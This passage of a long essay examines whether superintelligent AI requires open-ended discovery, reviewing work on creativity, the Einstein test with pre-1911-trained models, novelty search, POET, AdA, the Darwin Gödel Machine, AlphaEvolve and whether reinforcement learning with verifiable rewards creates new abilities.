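Genewein and colleagues write that if somebody handed us an ASI, we would certainly not recognize it by giving it only mundane tasks. Testing it directly against their own standard would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years. They suggest judging such systems partly by broad goals like general scientific progress, but note that sparse feedback makes this evaluation slow and noisy. The difficulty of recognizing an ASI is a good reason to use open-ended tasks, but calling them "essential" seems too strong. A system that settled a hundred famous conjectures in a day would be hard to mistake for an ordinary expert, even though people had already posed each of those problems.

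### Does AGI need it too?

Hughes and colleagues make their claim only about ASI, but Cao and Yang (2026) extend a similar idea to general intelligence in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. They find it hard to call a system generally intelligent if it can't innovate on its own, and they don't think innovation is a separate faculty that developers could add to reasoning, memory and planning.

Cao and Yang distinguish solving a problem within a frame from changing the frame. A frame consists of the available concepts, the solutions the system may consider, and the standard of success. Someone who knows only positive numbers can't subtract seven from five, however long they search. The problem became solvable when people invented negative numbers. Cao and Yang think current AI is very good at searching within frames that people supply, but rarely decides for itself when it needs a new concept.

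They also state when a new concept is worth having. For each problem f in some family, let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution that a system can find within a fixed search budget, or infinity if it can't find one. Let L′(f) be the same length once the system has the new concept. The concept must meet two conditions:

- The cost of defining the concept, plus the sum of L′(f) over the family, is less than the sum of L(f).
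- For some problems, L(f) is infinite but L′(f) is finite.

Suppose a cookbook contains ten dishes with white sauce and spends 50 words describing the sauce each time. Describing it once and then using its two-word name in each dish takes 70 words instead of 500, which is the kind of saving the first condition requires. The second condition concerns what can be found in limited time. A cook with one hour to invent a dish may come up with lasagne by thinking of "white sauce", but not by trying every mixture of flour, butter and milk.

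The conditions interfere with each other if read literally. If even one problem had no solution before, the old total is infinite, so any concept, even a clumsy one, meets the first condition if it makes the whole family solvable. Cao and Yang presumably intend the reduction to apply only to problems the system could already solve.

Even with good conditions, it may be hard to tell in advance which concepts will meet them. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap. People may need to have a concept before they can state the problems that would show its value.

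Cao and Yang consider a model that has never seen any mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would come up with the idea of "number" and keep it for later use. They believe no current system would, though they mention programs such as DreamCoder that, within narrow domains, turn recurring pieces of their own solutions into reusable functions.

Hardly any living person would pass this test either, in the sense that almost everyone who uses numbers learned them from someone else. A typical person rarely or never discovers anything new to humanity, yet nobody concludes that typical people lack general intelligence. Knowledge accumulates mainly in societies. Genewein and colleagues describe how our present concepts formed through a society-wide effort that took millennia, and Cao and Yang themselves attribute part of science's success to many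 researchers following their curiosity in different directions.

If an AGI has to match the median human, it doesn't need to keep making discoveries. It does need some ability to innovate, because ordinary people often improvise, such as by stopping a leak with whatever is in the drawer or finding a quicker way to do a new job. A system that couldn't improvise at all would fall short of the median human, and to that extent Cao and Yang are right. The requirement becomes much harder if "general" means matching the best that any human has done in every field, but an AGI in that sense would already be close to an ASI.

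### New to whom, and how new

Genewein and colleagues use distinctions from Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and machines, to describe how fixing a leak differs from founding a science. For Boden, a creative product is novel, surprising and valuable. It may be new only to its maker, which she calls P-creativity (for "psychological"), or new to humanity, which she calls H-creativity (for "historical"). The person who stops the leak is P-creative even if plumbers already know the trick.

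Boden also distinguishes three ways of being surprising:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as in a poetic image or a machine built from existing parts.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new recipe within an established cuisine.
- Transformative creativity creates a new way of thinking, as relativity, quantum theory and Cubism did.

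In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished expert commentators and proved very strong. Lee said afterwards that the program was surely creative. Genewein and colleagues agree, but classify the move as exploratory because people had supplied the game. They classify most AI achievements so far, including new theorems and predicted protein structures, as combinational or exploratory. They suggest that transformative creativity "may be the hallmark requirement of ASI", but add that in the arts this kind of creativity would take more than raw ability, since the value of a new style depends on audiences, critics and a changing culture.

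Transformation is a different requirement from open-endedness. AlphaGo is open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, yet on this account it never transformed anything. A physicist who founded one revolutionary theory and then retired would have been transformative without being open-ended. Genewein and colleagues' own standard for ASI also may not require transformation very often, because most research fields go most decades without a revolution.

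Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that agents based on language models can combine and explore but can't yet transform. Such an agent uses a model of human language to predict what is likely to come next, and acts on that prediction. Even when it writes itself a new tool, the tool comes from the same model, so they expect it to fill a gap in existing thought instead of going beyond it. They allow an exception if further training has pushed the model away from human patterns. This exception is large because reinforcement learning can reward successful behavior that no human has shown.

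Recent results also make the line harder to draw. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calling this a true conceptual advance. He thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature.

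Franceschelli and Musolesi think testing for transformative creativity may be impossible, because whoever designs the test must already have made the leap it requires. One way around this is to test for a leap that somebody made long ago.

### The Einstein test

One such test, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is whether an AI could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information that Einstein had. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a test for ASI, and quote a 2025 version in which Hassabis said that AI clearly could not yet do it. In February 2026 he gave a more exact version, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge from before a cutoff in 1911, then see whether it could reach the theory that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said, according to The Asia Business Daily's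 *DeepMind CEO*. This is a very strict requirement for AGI, since almost no physicist of 1911 would have met it.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) thinks language models are structurally unable to make the kind of "jump" that led Einstein to general relativity. Zahavy separates three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws consequences from premises, induction generalizes from many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find the theory by induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, so Einstein's jump must have been abductive. Zahavy concedes that a model could plausibly do the deductive work if given Einstein's assumptions.

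The historical part of this argument is persuasive, but the claim about structure is less so because models already do abduction on a small scale. For example, a model that reads an error message and guesses which line of a program caused it has proposed an explanation from a single observation. General relativity was a much bigger jump, and finding out how far models can jump needs an experiment.

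### Is the test fair?

In some ways a 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because a model trained on everything from before 1911 would already have some of the ideas Einstein used to develop general relativity. By then he had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from inside a closed elevator, which became the basis of the general theory.

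The wording of the question can give away even more. Einstein decided that gravity needed a new theory when most physicists were content with Newton's. If the testers ask for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they have already chosen the problem for the model, which turns an open-goal task into an open-answer one. The testers also know the answer, so if they pick out the one attempt in ten thousand that resembles general relativity, they have done part of the discovery themselves.

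The test is unfair to the model in other ways. Einstein worked on the theory for about eight years, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, while a model may get a few pages to reply. Genewein and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which a modern model is trained on as much text as usual but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. They are probably right, but no human being has made that leap either, since it took many people more than two centuries.

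Researchers have to train a new model from scratch on old text for this test, rather than use the best current model. Telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it knows, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper about using models with historical cutoffs to study the human mind.

 Researchers therefore have to train a new model from scratch on old text.

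### Attempts so far

Several groups have trained models on old text to see whether they can reach later discoveries. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to 张, Hla described experimental findings to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even gave it the elevator thought experiment. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without working out how the phenomena were related.

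Hla's models are tiny by current standards. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. According to the card, the standard version of the base model was trained on some text from after 1900, which is why Hla made a stricter one. A near miss from the standard version would prove very little, because the later text could have contributed to it.

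Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They filtered out documents that seemed too modern, but the model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A leak of this kind could invalidate a success on the Einstein test, and one modern footnote about curved spacetime might be enough.

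Old text is also poor material for training. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of compute, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff close to that date but only about 7 billion parameters.

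Nobody seems to have given the test to a strong AI, so the failures so far are weak evidence about what one could do with Einstein's information. A success would be more informative, but it would show only one major discovery, and open-endedness requires a system to keep making them.

Other approaches don't need old text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, although a model might still recognize the discovery underneath. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) splits a physicist's work into separate steps, such as finding a regularity and stating it so that others can apply it, and tests each one. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws. If AI could find simple theories there but not in the real world, the reason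 might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complex or too hard to test.

Mullainathan and colleagues tried something similar with gravity. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would work out the law of gravitation. As 张 reports, the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. The data were clean, so poor transcription can't explain the failure. But this model was specialized for orbits, and a general one that could write down a hypothesis and check it against the next system might do better.

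## Do fixed goals block the way to hard discoveries?

Whether developers need an open-ended process to build an ASI depends partly on which kinds of search reach hard goals. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley make the best-known argument, which is that aiming at a hard goal can stop a search from reaching it.

### The stepping-stone argument

Most search methods in machine learning score each attempt by how close it comes to the goal, keep the attempts with the best scores, and vary those to produce the next batch. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) warned that scoring attempts this way can prevent a search from ever reaching the goal.

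*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a person's fingers more tightly the harder they pull. To get out, the person must first push their fingers further in. A search that scored each move by how far the fingers had come out would discard that first move. Lehman and Stanley call such a score deceptive. Similarly, if a robot that can't yet walk is scored on the distance it covers, the robots that fall the farthest will score best at first, and falling farther probably doesn't lead to walking.

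The trouble comes from assuming that intermediate results will look more and more like the final one. Woolley (2012), whose dissertation Stanley supervised, thinks this assumption is often false. It is true for some goals, such as sharpening a knife, where you can judge progress by how well the knife cuts. But if the early stepping stones don't resemble the goal, a score based on resemblance will rank them low and the search will discard them. A designer who knew the stepping stones could write a better score, but Lehman and Stanley argue that this gets harder as the goal gets more ambitious. They therefore suggest rewarding whatever is new, hoping that what the search keeps will include the right stepping stones.

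### Novelty search in a maze

Novelty search works as follows:

1. Run each candidate and record what it did.
2. Compare this behavior with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their time.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbors, where k is a small number that the experimenter picks.
4. Let the candidates with the highest scores reproduce with random changes, and add any that pass a threshold to the archive.

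In the maze experiment, each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot, and its behavior was the robot's final position. The score was the average of the squared distances to the k nearest neighbors. With k = 3, a robot that stopped 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbors would score (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7. A robot that stopped in a corner where dozens had already stopped would score almost zero. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to determine when to end the search.

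The networks started small and could grow, so the search tended to find simple behaviors before complicated ones. Lehman and Stanley consider this one reason why novelty search is not the same as trying everything at random.

For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a score that rose as the robot finished closer to the goal in a straight line, and again with random scores. The numbers of runs that solved each maze were:

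| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search was also about three times as fast as rewarding closeness to the goal, needing 18,300 trials on average instead of 56,300. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and robots rewarded for closeness got stuck in them. Rewarding closeness there worked no better than selecting robots at random. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot, which walked 4.0 meters on average, compared with 2.9 meters when distance was the objective.

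Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so their results don't show how common deception is. Scoring the robots by their distance to the goal along the corridors would have removed the problem, because dead ends would have scored badly. But the designer would need to know the way through the maze to calculate that score, and nobody knows the way to a new scientific theory in advance.

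### What counts as different?

Novelty search doesn't need a goal, but someone has to decide which differences in behavior matter. Ending position was a convenient choice for a maze, since the goal is a position. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot only by its distance from the goal, which treats any two places equally far from the goal as the same. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

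The level of detail mattered much less. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path, instead of only its final position, made no significant difference. With a grid so coarse that it distinguished only 16 places, the search took about three times as long but still succeeded. A description can apparently be crude or very detailed as long as it doesn't hide the stepping stones.

A bigger problem is that novelty search solved the maze in only 5% of runs when its outer walls were removed, which was not significantly better than the 2% for the goal-directed method. Robots could wander off into a large empty area, where they could always find a new place to stop without learning anything about mazes. The space of all possible computer programs or scientific theories presumably resembles this maze more than the enclosed one, because most new programs and theories are useless.

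Lehman and Stanley don't claim that novelty search is better than goal-directed search in general. They suggest, for example, finding a rough solution with novelty search and then using an ordinary objective to improve it. They also cite a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while novelty combined with closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions.

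### POET, which also invents the problems

In novelty search the maze never changes. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the problems evolve as well. POET keeps a collection of two-dimensional obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated walker, and begins with one flat course. It then repeats three operations:

- It makes random changes to courses whose walkers are doing well. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, and gives priority to the most unusual.
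- It trains each walker on its own course, with an ordinary reward for moving forward efficiently and a penalty for falling.
- It tries walkers on each other's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

One run shows why the exchange matters. The walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle on its knees. POET created a new course with small stumps and put a copy of this walker on it. The copy kept tripping, but after several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. POET then tried the copy on the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling walker and, after more training, raised the score from 309 to 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling walker only on the flat course, it never stood up.

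They also tested whether direct training could solve courses that POET had produced and solved. For three courses, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, against a pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

A curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step toward the target did better. It often solved the easiest of three levels of difficult course but fell short on the harder two. Wang and colleagues gave it as much training as POET had spent on the target and the courses it descended from. This seems to favor POET a little, because it apparently leaves out POET's training on courses that didn't lead to the target. When they ran POET without exchanging walkers between courses, it solved none of the courses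 at the hardest level.

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with a second learning algorithm and 15 new target courses. Direct training and a gradual curriculum again did much worse than POET on courses from the middle and end of its runs, so the failure wasn't limited to one learning algorithm.

But in both papers, the targets were courses that POET had already solved, which favored POET over the other methods. The reverse test would be to choose a difficult course in advance and see whether POET ever reached it. Wang and colleagues concede that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target, which matters because people who want to build an ASI have one in mind.

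*Enhanced POET* also partly answered the question of what counts as different. The original program compared courses by features its designers had listed, such as the height of stumps. The new version treats a course as different if it changes the ranking of the walkers. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, and first on a course full of stumps. This measure required about 82% more training to produce equally varied and difficult courses, but it needs no list of features. It still depends on a reward written by people, which determines the ranking.

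The original POET stopped producing new, solvable challenges after about 20,000 rounds, when it had used up the kinds of obstacle its designers had allowed. The enhanced version, which could draw almost any landscape, was still producing them at 60,000 rounds, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues expected it to run out eventually too, and attributed this limit to the obstacle-course environment rather than the algorithm. They may be right, but nobody can test this until someone builds an environment without that limit.

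### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

When a world runs out of new tasks, one response is to build a much bigger one. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained the agent AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 simulated landscapes with 500,000 games. The games have rules such as "if the yellow sphere touches the black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears". Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several tries at each task and remembers its earlier tries.

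At any given moment, most of these tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything. The team therefore used automatic methods to pick tasks at the edge of AdA's abilities, which worked much better than picking at random. The chosen tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although nobody had programmed the methods to choose more complex ones. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved with practice about as quickly as human players did.

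Variety also helped, as agents trained on the full pool did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million tasks. But AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the network. One of the 30 hand-designed tasks required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever comes up in AdA's simulated world. People could solve this task, but AdA could not. This failure fits Jiang and colleagues' warning about learning from a fixed simulator.

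AdA is weak evidence against fixed goals, because every one of its 25 billion tasks has one. The agent receives a reward if and only if it meets the current task's goal. The wide range of tasks and their sensible order helped the agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

POET and AdA began with random networks, which contained no information about the world. A language model's training already provides a great deal of information about which changes to a program are worth trying, so deception might matter less in a search that uses one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) provides one of the few tests of the stepping-stone argument in this setting. Jeff Clune, who had worked on POET, was one of its senior authors.

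The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent reads records of its performance on a benchmark, proposes an improvement to itself, and rewrites its code. These edits change the tools and instructions around the language model but not the model itself. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to an archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. When choosing which agent to modify next, the system favors those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen.

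After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing Python software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included new tools for viewing and editing files and changes of method, such as making several attempts and picking the best. They also helped on SWE-bench when a newer language model was swapped in, with the starting agent scoring 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%, but a similar swap on Polyglot gained only about one percentage point.

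Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without its archive, so that it always modified its latest working version. It made very little progress on SWE-bench. This is weaker evidence for stepping stones than it may seem, because the version without an archive was not really a goal-directed search. It kept the newest agent whether or not it was better, so one bad change could spoil everything that came after.

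A greedy version, which always modified the agent with the highest score, makes a fairer comparison. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on a 50-task sample of Polyglot, while the full system reached 50.0% and 38.0%. The greedy version therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full system's improvement on both benchmarks. The remaining third may be due to stepping stones. In the SWE-bench run, the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents, and a greedy search would probably have abandoned that line. But the gap on the Polyglot sample was only four tasks, which could be partly luck. The full system's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the whole benchmark.

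The full system doesn't reward novelty the way novelty search does, either. People chose the benchmark and the rule for selecting parents, and the system can't change them. Zhang and colleagues recognize this limit and suggest that a later version could evolve the tasks along with the agents, "as in true open-ended processes".

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, has produced more discoveries than any of these systems, and its goals are completely fixed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains how it works. A person states a problem and usually supplies an evaluator, a program that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs that encode possible solutions. A language model changes some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

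*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's results on matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. The aim is to use as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, its method needed 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that Volker Strassen's work made available in 1969.

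AlphaEvolve borrows from the stepping-stone argument. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it balances scores against diversity using techniques such as separate "islands" of programs and MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a grid by traits such as length and complexity, and keeps the best one in each cell. A long, complex program can therefore survive without outscoring a short, simple one. As in novelty search, someone has to choose the traits, but MAP-Elites still selects programs by score within each cell.

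Two papers from 2026 keep this design and apply it to already posed problems with reliable verifiers. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses it to lower the best known upper bound on how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Each candidate program runs for about five hours and produces a single number, where lower is better. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar search to grids of zeros and ones, where the aim is to fit in as many ones as possible without creating forbidden patterns.

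Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison between a search that rewards only novelty and one that rewards only the score, with a language model proposing the candidates in both. The closest tests are in *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. Versions that showed the language model two or three other programs as "inspirations" beat AlphaEvolve's published result, while versions that only refined programs along a single line of descent did not. MAP-Elites also proved important. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, a naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system's result.

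However, the gains in the final scores were tiny. CodeEvolve reached 2.63598 for the 26 circles, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Every version optimized the same fixed score, so the tests show that diversity helps a goal-directed search, but not that the goal gets in the way.

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) points to a different bottleneck, a lack of outside information. It describes a similar system that can also look up research. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the starting program scored 0.791. Evolution that relied only on the language model's existing knowledge raised this to 0.797, and found nothing better after the first generation. With research, the score reached 0.815 without any change of goal.

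### From useful to necessary

Keeping a varied collection of candidates helps on some hard problems, and the stepping-stone argument plausibly explains why. But an ASI requires an open-ended process only if every more direct method fails, and the experiments tested only a few such methods, each for a limited time. A method that fails in five attempts on an obstacle course might succeed with a better reward, a larger network or some prior knowledge of walking. Some researchers think that maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment would be enough for general intelligence.

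The argument also doesn't show that goals are the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the microwave oven came from people who studied radar, not from people who wanted to heat food. That is a good example of an unexpected stepping stone, but the radar researchers also had a fairly definite goal. The example seems to show that a solution to one problem often helps with another, which is a reason to pursue many goals at once and share the results. POET does both, and each of its walkers trains for a fixed reward.

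Lehman and Stanley could reply that deception gets worse as goals become more ambitious, so small experiments would understate the difficulty of reaching something like an ASI. This is plausible, but a more ambitious goal also usually means a larger space to search, and searching for novelty alone did badly in a larger space. Both methods failed in at least 95% of runs in the maze without outer walls. We can't infer much from either result about a search through possible minds.

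## Can a model trained on existing data keep discovering new things?

Fixed data might prevent hard discoveries even if fixed goals don't. Developers train language models mainly to predict text that people have already written. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model can't keep producing new things, and that building an ASI will therefore require something more.

### The fixed-data argument

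A foundation model has learned the patterns in its training data, so an observer could learn them too. After that, only random variation in the model's output can surprise the observer. The average loss stops rising, as it does with the noisy television, and the novelty condition fails. Hughes and colleagues conclude that current foundation models aren't open-ended for any observer who can model their training data.

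No human is such an observer. Even for talkie, a small model trained on pre-1931 text, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 4,000 years to read the training data. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model may look open-ended to people for this sort of reason if the subject is broad. They reply that the limits show up on narrower tasks such as planning, where models of the time often failed to find new and correct solutions. But those failures are evidence about particular models and don't support the logical argument. Hughes and colleagues also regard humans as the most important observers, and the logical argument doesn't apply to humans.

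Someone who had learned all the data could still be surprised by its consequences. The rules of chess had been settled for centuries when, in 1983, Ken Thompson used a computer to analyze every position with two bishops against a knight. He found that the bishops can usually force a win, although experts had believed since the 1850s that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a certain defensive position. The result followed entirely from the rules, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have foreseen it, but no such observer exists. Theorems follow from axioms in the same way, and AI systems have proved some that people had failed to prove for decades.

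Hughes and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that people often make discoveries in narrow subjects by experiment and reasoning, without vast amounts of data. They also concede that a model's output depends on its context, the text it is given. A system could in principle use that context to recombine ideas in an open-ended way, if something outside the model checked the results. The fixed-data argument therefore seems sound for a model that answers each question with no memory of earlier ones, but it is much weaker for a system that reasons at length, tests its conclusions and builds on the ones that pass.

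Their practical claim is easier to defend. They doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a dataset in advance that would produce an ASI, though they accept that it's possible in principle, because any ASI will have learned from some total body of data. To learn how to make discoveries, a model would need many examples of discoveries in progress, and people seldom record these well. Journal articles, for example, usually leave out the experiments that didn't work. In 2024 they therefore expected the gains from scaling up training on passive data to "soon plateau".

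This forecast is hard to check because developers stopped relying on passive data alone. AI progress as a whole has not leveled off. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that performance on many benchmarks has risen faster in recent years, often until models reached the top of the scale. But they suggest that developers may overcome a shortage of good text by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. That is close to what Hughes and colleagues recommended, so continued progress doesn't refute them.

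### Learning from answers that a program can check

The main change since 2024 is the growth of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks mathematical answers or runs tests on code. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because automatic checks were available. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the method needs no human feedback and that the model learns from reasoning steps it has generated itself.

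In a common version called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so the algorithm makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

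A model trained this way learns from more than what people wrote, because the verifier identifies which of the model's own attempts work. But people still pose the problems, and the verifier doesn't help with a problem the model never solves.

### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can take a model beyond what it could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts therefore has about a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@256 stays about the same.

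Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
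|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was about four times as likely as before to solve a training problem on a single attempt, but it solved slightly fewer problems when given 256 attempts. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and a version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the model it was trained from hadn't.

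Lucky guesses could distort these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They saw the same trend in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

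One proposed explanation is that a language model relies on what it learned from human writing because it has too many possible outputs to find correct solutions by starting from random text. Attempts that stray far from what it learned are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did raise the whole pass@k curve, which suggests that new ways of reasoning have to come from outside the model.

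Others think that Yue and colleagues stopped too early. Liu and colleagues' ProRL method trains for more steps on a wider range of tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they hold that this can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes lasting gains on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but plateaus on others. In a smaller test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one solved 19, so the developers canceled a longer run. However, they had not tried ProRL's method, and a difference of one problem in 30 is weak evidence.

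The results also depend on the task. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that work with large bodies of information, found improvements across the whole range of attempts, including on prompts where every earlier attempt had failed. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found that command-line agents mostly kept the same groupings of skills after training (a correlation of 0.83), but the skills they used on any given task changed much more (a correlation of 0.27). Reinforcement learning seems to have made these agents better at choosing when to use skills they already had.

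### How small improvements can add up

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, where the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7^5). Wang and colleagues tested this by training models only on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the individual steps. They regard this as the emergence of a new ability.

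In the five-step example, calling the solution "new" seems too strong, because the untrained model would still solve the problem about 27% of the time if given 128 attempts. But the distinction between a new solution and a more likely one matters less as problems get longer. With ten steps, the same improvement reduces the average number of attempts needed from about 170,000 to 35. With a limit of a thousand attempts, the problem would go from practically impossible to easy, even though no single step was new to the model.

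*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model would fail however many attempts it made. Hardly anything could meet this strict definition, because language models normally give at least a tiny probability to every possible text. Yue and colleagues themselves note that an astronomical number of random attempts would eventually produce any solution. It is more useful to ask what a model can do within a practical number of attempts.

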